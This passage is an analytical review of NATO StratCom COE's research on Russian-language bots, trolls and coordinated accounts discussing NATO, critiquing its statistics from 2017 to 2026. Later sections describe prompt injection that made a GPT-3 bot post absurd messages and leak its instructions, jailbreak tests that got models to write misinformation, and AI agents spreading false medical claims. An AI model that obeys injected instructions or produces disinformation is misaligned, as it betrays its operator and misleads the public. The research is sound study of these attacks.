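By January 2018, bots' share of messages had fallen to 55% in Russian and 31% in English. The Centre credited Twitter's clean-up because VK showed no similar fall. From September 2017 to January 2018, it counted a steady 1,300 or so posts about NATO a week on VK, and about 1,750 from human accounts on Russian-language Twitter. Only Twitter's bots posted less over that period, and for eight weeks in a row they posted less than people did. A drop in news about NATO should have reduced all three counts.

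The steady line for human accounts is the better control because it comes from the same platform and conversation. But the comparison begins in September, when much of the collapse in bot activity had already happened. The Centre counted more than 2,000 bot messages about Estonia in March 2017 and 52 in October. There is no VK data for the decline between spring and September to separate the effect of Twitter's actions from that of the end of the exercise season.

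The improvement was also fragile. In March 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, Russian-language bot posts about NATO passed 11,000 a month, the highest level the Centre had yet seen. The number on VK stayed flat. NATO StratCom COE suggested that Twitter's new measures were better at catching steady automation than sudden surges. That is plausible, and if so, Twitter had reduced everyday spam, but bot operators could still mount a surge.

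### The growth of anonymous accounts

As bots declined, anonymous accounts took up more of the conversation and behaved differently. In March 2017, 15% of tweets in the sample addressed another user. By January 2018, more than half of the Russian tweets and more than 30% of the English ones did. The Centre attributed this to organised trolling, although it acknowledged that Twitter had contributed by letting users tag up to 50 people in a post and making such posts more visible.

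In the spring of 2018 the Centre could recognise only 7% of Russian-language accounts as people or institutions. The other 93%, the most quoted number from this period, were bots, news accounts, hybrids and anonymous users. Bots were 38% of all accounts, so more than half of all accounts were merely unidentifiable or belonged to news outlets. The equivalent figure for English was 55%.

The Centre wrongly concluded from these numbers that possibly inauthentic content was more than six times as dense in the Russian-language space as in the English-language one. English had more than six times the proportion of *recognisable* accounts (45% against 7%), but the proportion of unrecognisable accounts was only 1.7 times as high in Russian (93% against 55%). These are also shares of accounts, not of content.

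The share of English-language messages written by anonymous accounts also rose, reaching 44% in July 2018, when President Trump travelled to Europe for the NATO summit, compared with an average of 25% since March 2017. In a sample of these messages, NATO StratCom COE found that four in ten came from ardent Trump supporters and two in ten from passionate opponents. That autumn, anonymous accounts posted 46% of English-language messages about NATO in Poland, compared with 29% of those about the Baltic states. NATO StratCom COE called the gap "anomalous and persistent" and thought some of the messaging was probably artificial.

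American party politics is a simpler explanation for much of it. Poland was buying US missiles and offering to pay for a base called Fort Trump, so it came up in arguments about Trump, as Estonia rarely did, and partisan Americans often post anonymously. The Centre's later work on QAnon supports this explanation. The Centre found that QAnon users had little interest in NATO, and that their accounts entered the sample in bursts when a prominent figure in their circle mentioned it. Anonymous accounts were the largest group among the QAnon accounts that Twitter deleted in January 2021. Some of the people behind them ran several accounts, so not all were honest participants, but the pattern can be explained without a foreign campaign.

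Anonymous accounts remained a larger group than bots. In autumn 2020, when the Russian bot share reached its low of 21%, they wrote half the Russian-language tweets in the sample and 40% of the English ones, according to NATO StratCom COE. The disputed election in Belarus also drew more people with recognisable identities into the Russian conversation that quarter, and their share of messages rose from 14% to 18%.

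### Exercises and Sputnik stories

In 2019, after nearly three years of monitoring, the Centre reported that whenever NATO held an exercise, inauthentic accounts amplified hostile coverage of it in pro-Kremlin media. The peaks in activity that summer coincided with three exercises in the region. In July, when there were no exercises, Twitter activity was less than half the May–June level.

On 5 May 2019 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that a NATO soldier had climbed a Soviet war memorial in Estonia with a grenade launcher. Bots and VK groups produced nearly 70% of that day's mentions. Other state media picked up the story, and DFRLab, an American group that studies disinformation, counted 54 Russian-language news items about it over the next three days. A month earlier, a typing error had turned the Latvian exercise Iron Spear into "Iron Spread", and the mistake was repeated by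 dozens of outlets and many more bots, whose operators were not reading the posts.

This kind of mechanical copying can produce peaks that nobody planned, because headlines about exercises readily match the Centre's search terms. In the first issue, activity from human accounts rose and fell with that of bots. The timing therefore shows that bots depended on the news, but it is weak evidence that someone activated them for exercises.

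Russia's Zapad war games in September 2017 offer better evidence of deliberate targeting. Russian-language articles hardly connected the war games with NATO's presence. In English, RT and Sputnik repeatedly ran stories about Western "hysteria" and pointed instead to NATO's exercises in Poland. Links to RT's website rose from a negligible share of English-language content to 16%. Indiscriminate copying cannot explain why the message differed between the two audiences. But the media outlets chose the message, and bots, trolls and sympathisers all helped to spread it.

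Posting also peaked around political events. A third of all bot posts in the winter of 2019–20 appeared in the four days around NATO's London meeting. But some events that seemed likely to attract more posts did not. In the two months around the Latvian election of October 2018, messages about NATO and Latvia fell to a third of their usual level.

### Groups on VK

Bots seemed about as common on VK as on Russian Twitter in 2019, but they mattered less on VK because most people there read groups. The Centre mapped 4,000 VK communities that discussed NATO and sorted them by shared membership. Radical pro-Kremlin, nationalist, military and pro-Donbas communities received half of all views of NATO material. State media pages received another 26% from far fewer posts. Three nationalist and pro-Donbas groups received more than 2.5 million of roughly 11 million views in one quarter.

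Real users could also spread fabricated content, so a low bot share does not show whether content is true. Throughout 2018, a text thanking Russia for giving half of Europe and Asia their independence circulated on VK. It was attributed to Veikko Korhonen, an invented Finnish blogger whose profile picture shows a Helsinki climate scientist. About 230 groups shared the story, but NATO StratCom COE estimated that human users posted 67% of the messages about Korhonen, compared with 14% of VK messages about NATO in the region overall.

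### Before the invasion of Ukraine

For the last report in the series, Fredheim and Stolze went back through the data up to 20 February 2022, four days before Russia invaded Ukraine, to see whether bot activity had given any warning. Automated posts had flooded social media when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and many analysts expected a similar wave before any new attack. In the winter of 2021–22, military analysts thought the troops on Ukraine's border made war probable. Social scientists tended to be more doubtful, partly because they saw little messaging that would prepare Russians for war.

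NATO StratCom COE concluded that bot volumes were too low to signal an invasion, even in hindsight. Bots posted 30% of 12,700 Russian-language tweets over nearly seven months, or about 19 a day, compared with 14 a day in the previous half-year. In March 2017, they had posted more than 60 a day about Estonia alone. Bots' share of Russian-language tweets fell from 36% to 30% even as their daily number rose, so anyone watching only the percentage would have missed the increase.

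For February to July 2021, by contrast, NATO StratCom COE had reported the largest increase in inauthentic Russian-language activity since 2017. Inauthentic accounts were disproportionately active in April, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, but no invasion followed that spring. A forecaster who relied on bot activity would have raised a false alarm in 2021 and missed the attack in 2022. Two cases are too few to settle whether bot activity can predict an attack, but they are not encouraging.

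The bots' posts followed the news and official statements. They repeated claims that NATO's enlargement was illegitimate and that the West was escalating, and peaked when Western leaders said that NATO would not fight in Ukraine. The bots had been more active in November 2021, during the crisis over migrants crossing from Belarus, when bots on VK blamed "European fascists" for staging chaos at the border.

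Fredheim and Stolze studied the claim of "genocide" in the Donbas separately because some other analyses had found unusual activity in the ten days before the invasion, for instance in tweets that mentioned both "genocide" and "Donbas". They found that nearly all of these tweets also mentioned Putin. The burst of tweets came after he used the word "genocide" at a press conference with the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, on 15 February, and accounts then elaborated on the claim. The timing and the shared reference to Putin are good evidence that he launched the narrative and that it then spread on social media, though they don't rule out organised amplification afterwards.

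The Centre also looked at retweets, which it excludes when calculating the share of bot activity, and found that 80% of the most popular Russian-language tweets mentioning NATO were critical of the Kremlin. Ukrainians and Russian speakers who opposed intervention had driven most of the growth in the conversation.

Fredheim and Stolze offered several explanations for the weak pro-Kremlin showing. The message may have been easier to mock than to believe, Twitter may have limited its reach, or propagandists may have concentrated on Russians at home through television and VK, where posts about NATO rose by half. They also speculated that the people running propaganda accounts sensed, or had heard, that this was a bad time to act on their own initiative. Later events fit that last idea and suggest that the propagandists did not know about the plan to invade. A Telegram channel that coordinated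 the messaging appeared only hours after the invasion began, and the authorities blocked Western platforms intermittently, after news of Russian failures had spread.

The Centre was too confident, however, when it wrote that any obvious signals would be clearly detectable through its data on NATO. The bot shares cover only posts that name NATO together with Poland or a Baltic state, so a campaign purely about Ukraine could have grown large without appearing in them. The separate searches for "Donbas" and "genocide" reduce this problem but cover only one narrative.

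### How the press reported the figures

Many readers learned of these figures through news stories. The most common change in those stories was from "Russian-language bots" to Russian or Kremlin bots. bne IntelliNews's phrase "traceable to Moscow" was an early example. 4liberty.eu, a liberal commentary site, attributed more than 80% of the Russian-language tweets to pro-Kremlin robotic accounts, although the Centre had called most of them apolitical. Majalla's *NATO Says Russian "Robotrolling" is Becoming More Sophisticated* treated "robotrolling" as the researchers' term for Russian propaganda on social media, and so counted the whole 84% as Russian propaganda.

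Some bots spread messages that opposed the Kremlin's position. In spring 2018, bots promoted Ukrainian news reports that favoured Ukraine joining NATO. On Russia's Navy Day in 2019, many anti-Kremlin bots on VK complained that the government had neglected the fleet.

Coverage of the reports could also make the sample seem broader than it was. The *Kremlin Watch Briefing*, published by the Czech think tank European Values, reported the second issue's numbers correctly under a headline about "Russian bots". It then said that 60% of active Russian-language accounts seemed to be automated, without repeating that these were accounts posting about NATO in four countries. A reader could easily think this figure covered all of Russian-language Twitter. The briefing took the sentence almost word for word from the Centre's own summary.

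By 2019 the coverage had become more careful about the subject, though not about its tone. StopFake (2019), a Ukrainian fact-checking site, called the 55% for that summer "staggering", but compared it with the revised 47% for the previous quarter rather than the printed 43%, which made the rise smaller. The headline of *Bots on the Ground* (2019), from Lithuania's public broadcaster LRT, called the bots "bot-networks", which implies coordination that the percentage does not measure. The Baltic Times had already reported the figures accurately in 2017, giving the shares of accounts and messages separately and describing which tweets the Centre had counted.

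## What the Centre has measured since 2022

In October 2022 the Centre replaced Robotrolling with the Virtual Manipulation Brief. The new series also covers Russian messaging about the alliance in general, online campaigns against Ukraine, and platforms other than Twitter and VK, including Telegram. It reported bot shares until June 2024. In 2025 the Centre began measuring coordination instead, meaning accounts that act together, whether or not software runs them.

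The war had moved much of the activity elsewhere. The first issue, *Russia's Struggle to Circumvent Sanctions and Communicate Its War Against Ukraine* (Fredheim and Stolze, NATO StratCom COE, 2022), found that Russian state media journalists were using Telegram as a hub. When Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, posted there at 15.45, the post appeared on her VK page at 15.46, on Facebook at 15.47 and on Twitter at 15.50. In four weeks that spring she tweeted 150 items from RT, all of them visible in the EU even though the EU had banned RT. The old labels fit this badly, because Simonyan is a real and well-known person but software apparently did much of the posting.

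The first issue also focused more on reach. Fredheim and Stolze estimated that in March 2022 the reach of pro-Kremlin posts about NATO on VK, relative to Twitter, was about a hundred times its normal level. They based this on a fortyfold rise on VK since January and a fall of more than half on Twitter. But their view counts for pro-Kremlin VK groups rose 23-fold, from 2.2 million in January to 50 million in March, which would make the relative increase nearer fiftyfold, still a very large shift.

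### The last bot shares

| Edition | Period | Russian tweets | English tweets | VK posts by individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | spring 2022 | 18% | 5.5% | – |
| October 2022 | Jun–Aug 2022 | 22% | 9% | 35% |
| June 2023 | Sep 2022–Apr 2023 | 24% | 12% | 37% |
| December 2023 | May–Oct 2023 | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| June 2024 | Nov 2023–May 2024 | 15% | 7% | 38% |

The Twitter figures up to October 2023 are a reasonable continuation of the old series, because they come from the same lead author and cover posts in the same two languages about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland. The VK figures need more care, because the first issue counted posts in groups and Fredheim excluded them from the next one. The 35% for summer 2022 comes from his later comparison and is close to the shares of individual posts from 2019 and 2020. The 15% in the last Robotrolling issue therefore probably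 reflected a different denominator rather than a sudden fall in bot activity.

NATO StratCom COE described the rise in the bot share in summer 2022 as an increase in fake activity, but attributed it to ordinary users losing interest. If ordinary users post less, the share can rise even when bots don't post more. At a bot share of 18%, other accounts write 4.6 posts for every bot post (82/18), and at 22% they write 3.5 (78/22). The share would therefore rise by the full four points if other accounts posted 22% less and bots posted as much as before.

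The 2024 figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The Centre brought in Osavul, a company that sells software for tracking influence campaigns, to prepare *Hijacking Reality* (2024). *Hijacking Reality* warned in a footnote that refinements to bot detection might cause "minor variations", but the Russian share fell by nine points and the English share by five. The new figures also included reposts and comments, while Robotrolling had excluded retweets. Some bots may have left Twitter, but these figures are not evidence of it.

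Osavul also detected bots differently. It collected comments, searched them for groups of similar messages, and then checked the accounts that posted those messages for abnormal posting or membership of a network. The search for similar messages could miss an automated account that writes something new each time. The last bot share therefore already partly measured coordination.

### Language models and bot detection

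Fredheim (2023), in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Social Media Analysis*, warned that accounts run by the best language models seldom show the copied text, repetitive names and mismatched profile pictures that expose older bots. But he thought careless operators would leave other signs. A bot may post a model's refusals, as some accounts in Yang and Menczer's botnet did, or unexpectedly switch language. Texts produced in bulk tend to have similar greetings and paragraph lengths. Models are also bad at making random choices. When a researcher repeatedly asked one for a number between one and a hundred, it chose 42 about 10% of the time. Patterns like this could expose a network when they appear across thousands of posts, though a single instance is not evidence of one.

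Outsiders can also provoke a mistake through prompt injection, in which someone replies to a bot with instructions and the language model follows them as if they came from its operator. Twitter users did this to a bot that promoted remote jobs using OpenAI's GPT-3. They got it to post absurd messages and its own operating instructions, and it had to shut down after hundreds of people joined in.

These methods find careless operators. In 2024, Osavul searched Twitter for posted refusals, then read the same accounts' other posts to see what the bots posted when they worked properly. They commented on American politics, religion and the economy, and some described photographs. This is useful evidence about those accounts, but the sample excluded bots that never posted a refusal.

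Software that detects AI-written text doesn't fill the gap. In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) tested three of the better commercial detectors on 40 texts, ten human-written and ten AI-written in each of German and Russian. One detector, Hive, classified all 40 as human. The best, Scribbr, correctly identified seven of the ten German AI texts and all ten Russian ones, and wrongly flagged one human text. In a further test on 450 generated texts, Scribbr became unreliable below about 25 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

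Haiduchyk and colleagues then applied text and image detectors to posts about farmers' protests. The tools flagged 548 of about 25,000 Facebook posts and 478 of about 25,000 VK posts, or roughly 2% on each platform. Scribbr had wrongly flagged one of 20 human texts, a sample too small to give a precise error rate, but even a 2% error rate could produce most of those flags.

Searching for repeated wording worked better than the detector. The detector had flagged 23 Facebook posts with the same message about toxic Ukrainian wheat, and a search for similar wording found another 211 on Facebook, VK and Twitter. The detector had therefore flagged only about one in ten of the posts. Haiduchyk and colleagues suspected that people had edited some of the others after a model wrote them. The message also appeared in French, Dutch and Romanian. Some accounts had posted within the same minute, and several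 shared a screenshot of a ten-month-old article.

Language models also changed the Centre's own work. Fredheim used GPT-4 to classify 650,000 posts by topic and attitude to NATO, at a cost of $130. He grouped the posts into narratives and submitted the most common narratives in about 3,000 requests, rather than submitting each post separately. He admitted that this method was blunt, since a story about Finns celebrating their NATO membership counts as positive even if the people sharing it are mocking them. He reported no comparison with human labels.

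The most important figure in that issue was for hyperactive anonymous troll accounts, which mostly replied to other people's posts. Their share of Russian-language posts mentioning NATO rose from about 1% at the start of the war to 10% in November 2022, and was 10% again in March–April 2023. Fredheim suggested AI or weaker moderation under Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, as possible causes, but the data aren't enough to separate the two. The Russian bot share rose by only two percentage points over roughly the same period.

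### Paid verification

In December 2023 the Centre looked at accounts that had bought Twitter's blue badge, which by then gave their posts more prominence. Fredheim (2023), in *Verified Propagandists and the Hamas-Israel War*, used a language model to find active users who consistently took a pro-Kremlin line, then checked them by hand. This left 117 newly verified accounts. On average, their posts received 109% more views and 72% more retweets after verification.

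The prominence these accounts paid for probably contributed to this, but there was no comparison group of similar accounts that didn't pay. Users may also buy a badge when their audience is already growing, and the war in Gaza brought a surge of attention in the last weeks of the data. The estimate that the accounts could have earned $127,500 from advertising is weaker still, because it multiplies 15 billion views by an outside estimate of $8.50 per million and assumes Twitter paid for every view.

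Bot detection would not have found this problem. People can run such accounts under their usual names and write every post themselves.

### From bots to coordination

The 2024 issue identified 17 coordinated groups spread over 344 sources, mainly on Telegram and Twitter. Osavul searched for accounts that posted similar content about NATO and behaved in similar ways, then calculated "metrics and proofs of coordination" for each candidate group. It did not publish the metrics or the thresholds.

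One Russian-language group had 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites, more than a third of all the sources. Software ran the whole network, copying political news and adding AI-written articles with invented facts. Each Telegram post linked to two other channels in the group, and the pairs rarely repeated. The channels had only 4,675 subscribers, or 36 each on average, and the websites had about 50,000 visits a month. Three English-language groups had 438,492 subscribers with only 46 channels between them, many impersonating American celebrities and politicians, so the number of coordinated accounts is a poor guide to influence.

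For its *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (2025), NATO StratCom COE rebuilt its data collection and expanded it from two platforms to ten. The original two were presumably Twitter and VK, the source of the bot shares, since Osavul had already worked with more. The Centre estimated that about 7.9% of the interactions it tracked showed "statistics-based signs of coordination". It also found that bursts of Kremlin-aligned messages were about twice as frequent as pro-Western ones, and three times as frequent among posts that appeared on more than one platform.

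The 7.9% is a share of interactions, so it doesn't continue Robotrolling's series of bot shares or show that manipulation has fallen since then. The other 92.1% wasn't necessarily authentic, because a fake account can be active without coordinating with anyone. The figure also covers only what the Centre tracked.

NATO StratCom COE took the bursts as a sign of the broader reach and tighter synchronisation of "Kremlin-orchestrated operations". That goes too far, because if the sample had twice as many active Kremlin-aligned accounts, it might contain twice as many bursts even if both sides behaved alike. Accounts can also align with the Kremlin without taking orders from it.

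### What each measure gets wrong

A bot share depends on judgements about what each account is. A coordination share depends on judgements about how accounts behave together, and so on how often they would post alike by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 unconnected people each post once a day at a random minute. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 1,440 chance of posting in the same minute:

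499,500 / 1,440 ≈ 347 pairs a day

A single match is therefore worthless as evidence. Requiring a pair to match on at least three days out of ten would cut the expected number of accidental pairs to about 0.02 if people posted at random minutes, but they don't. If all 1,000 respond to the news within the same hour each day, the chance of a match rises to 1 in 60, and the same rule produces about 250 accidental pairs. A test that ignores the news cycle will wrongly flag many unconnected people as coordinated.

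The two measures treat some common cases quite differently:

| Case | In the bot share? | In the coordination share? |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper feed that posts its own headlines | Yes | Only if other accounts repeat them |
| Paid trolls who post an agreed text by hand | Only if they look automated | Probably |
| Volunteers who openly post a slogan at an agreed hour | Usually not | Probably |
| One AI-run account with varied posts | Probably not | No |
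| Many AI-run accounts with varied texts and timing | Probably not | Only if they share links, targets or other habits |

Coordination is the better measure for finding organised campaigns, especially now that copied text is a less reliable clue. But researchers also have to judge whether the coordination is deceptive, because a trade union and a troll factory can both ask people to post the same thing at the same time.

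### Tests of AI-run accounts

The Centre avoids some of these problems in its annual experiments by buying the fake activity itself. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for non-political posts on seven platforms in late 2025, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed 50.4% of these accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. TikTok had removed 4% and VK 96%. Yet about 70% of the fake engagement on VK was still there after four weeks, so removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it delivered.

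The Centre could run a bot classifier on these accounts and report how many it detects, though commercial bots may be easier to spot than political ones.

The researchers also built a system that wrote posts with GPT-4o, made matching images and videos, and published them on every platform tested without further human help. For the same report, the company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly interacted with one another. The newer ones posted less, used fewer hashtags and commented under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people would read them. Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 to be inauthentic. This figure covers only one event and measures something different from the earlier bot shares.

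If Cyabra is right, new bots also leave fewer signs of coordination, because they have fewer links to one another. The Centre's new measure may therefore miss more of them as they improve.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), which the Centre published in April, reports tests of eight language models. Testers sent each model prompts designed to get around its safeguards and counted how often it broke the rules. For misinformation, the rate ran from 5.75% for Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet to 80% for an open model that someone had deliberately stripped of its safety training. The report treats such models as the critical danger, but two ordinary models had misinformation rates nearly as high, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71.25% and DeepSeek-R1 at 74.25%. For other harmful content, the stripped model's rate was 74.5% and the next highest was 30.5%. The tests did not measure whether anyone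 would believe what the models wrote.

The report's most dramatic evidence is much weaker. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a seven-day campaign in which AI agents spread false claims about heart medication, starting in a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety. They report that it reached more than 85,000 people, that 347 genuine users repeated the claims and that searches for "natural heart supplements" rose by 35%. But they don't explain who ran the campaign, how they identified genuine users or what they compared the searches with. The campaign may have been a simulation, in which case these figures don't measure human behaviour. If it was real, it exposed anxious patients to false medical advice, and the report should have explained how anyone approved that. The figures should not be treated as evidence until the Centre clarifies this.

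Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend that defenders prioritise detecting coordination over moderating content. They also want Western governments to develop the same AI tools for offensive use, so the Centre is no longer writing only about defence.

### The loss of Twitter data

Repeating the old Twitter measurements became much harder in 2023. Twitter closed its academic access programme and set the price of the top tier of its API, the channel through which outside software requests data, at $42,000 a month (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024, *RIP Twitter API*). Reuters reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform (The Japan Times, 2023). Sheila Dang of Reuters wrote that almost none of the researchers she interviewed could afford the new prices.

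Twitter's cheapest paid tier is too small for a study like Robotrolling. It gave 10,000 tweets a month for $100, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter*. That would cover the tweets in Robotrolling's last sample, which had 57,700 over nearly seven months, or about 8,500 a month. But to label an account, a researcher must also look at what else it posts. Collecting just 100 tweets from each of the 3,500 accounts in the second issue would take 350,000 tweets, or 35 months of the allowance.

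The Centre carried on, and Fredheim reported in late 2023 that ending free access had made no significant difference to the number of automated accounts. But even researchers who can pay for access can't fully recreate the earlier samples, because many of the accounts have disappeared, including about 900 in six months of 2018 alone. Checking the 2017 figures properly would require the Centre's own archive.
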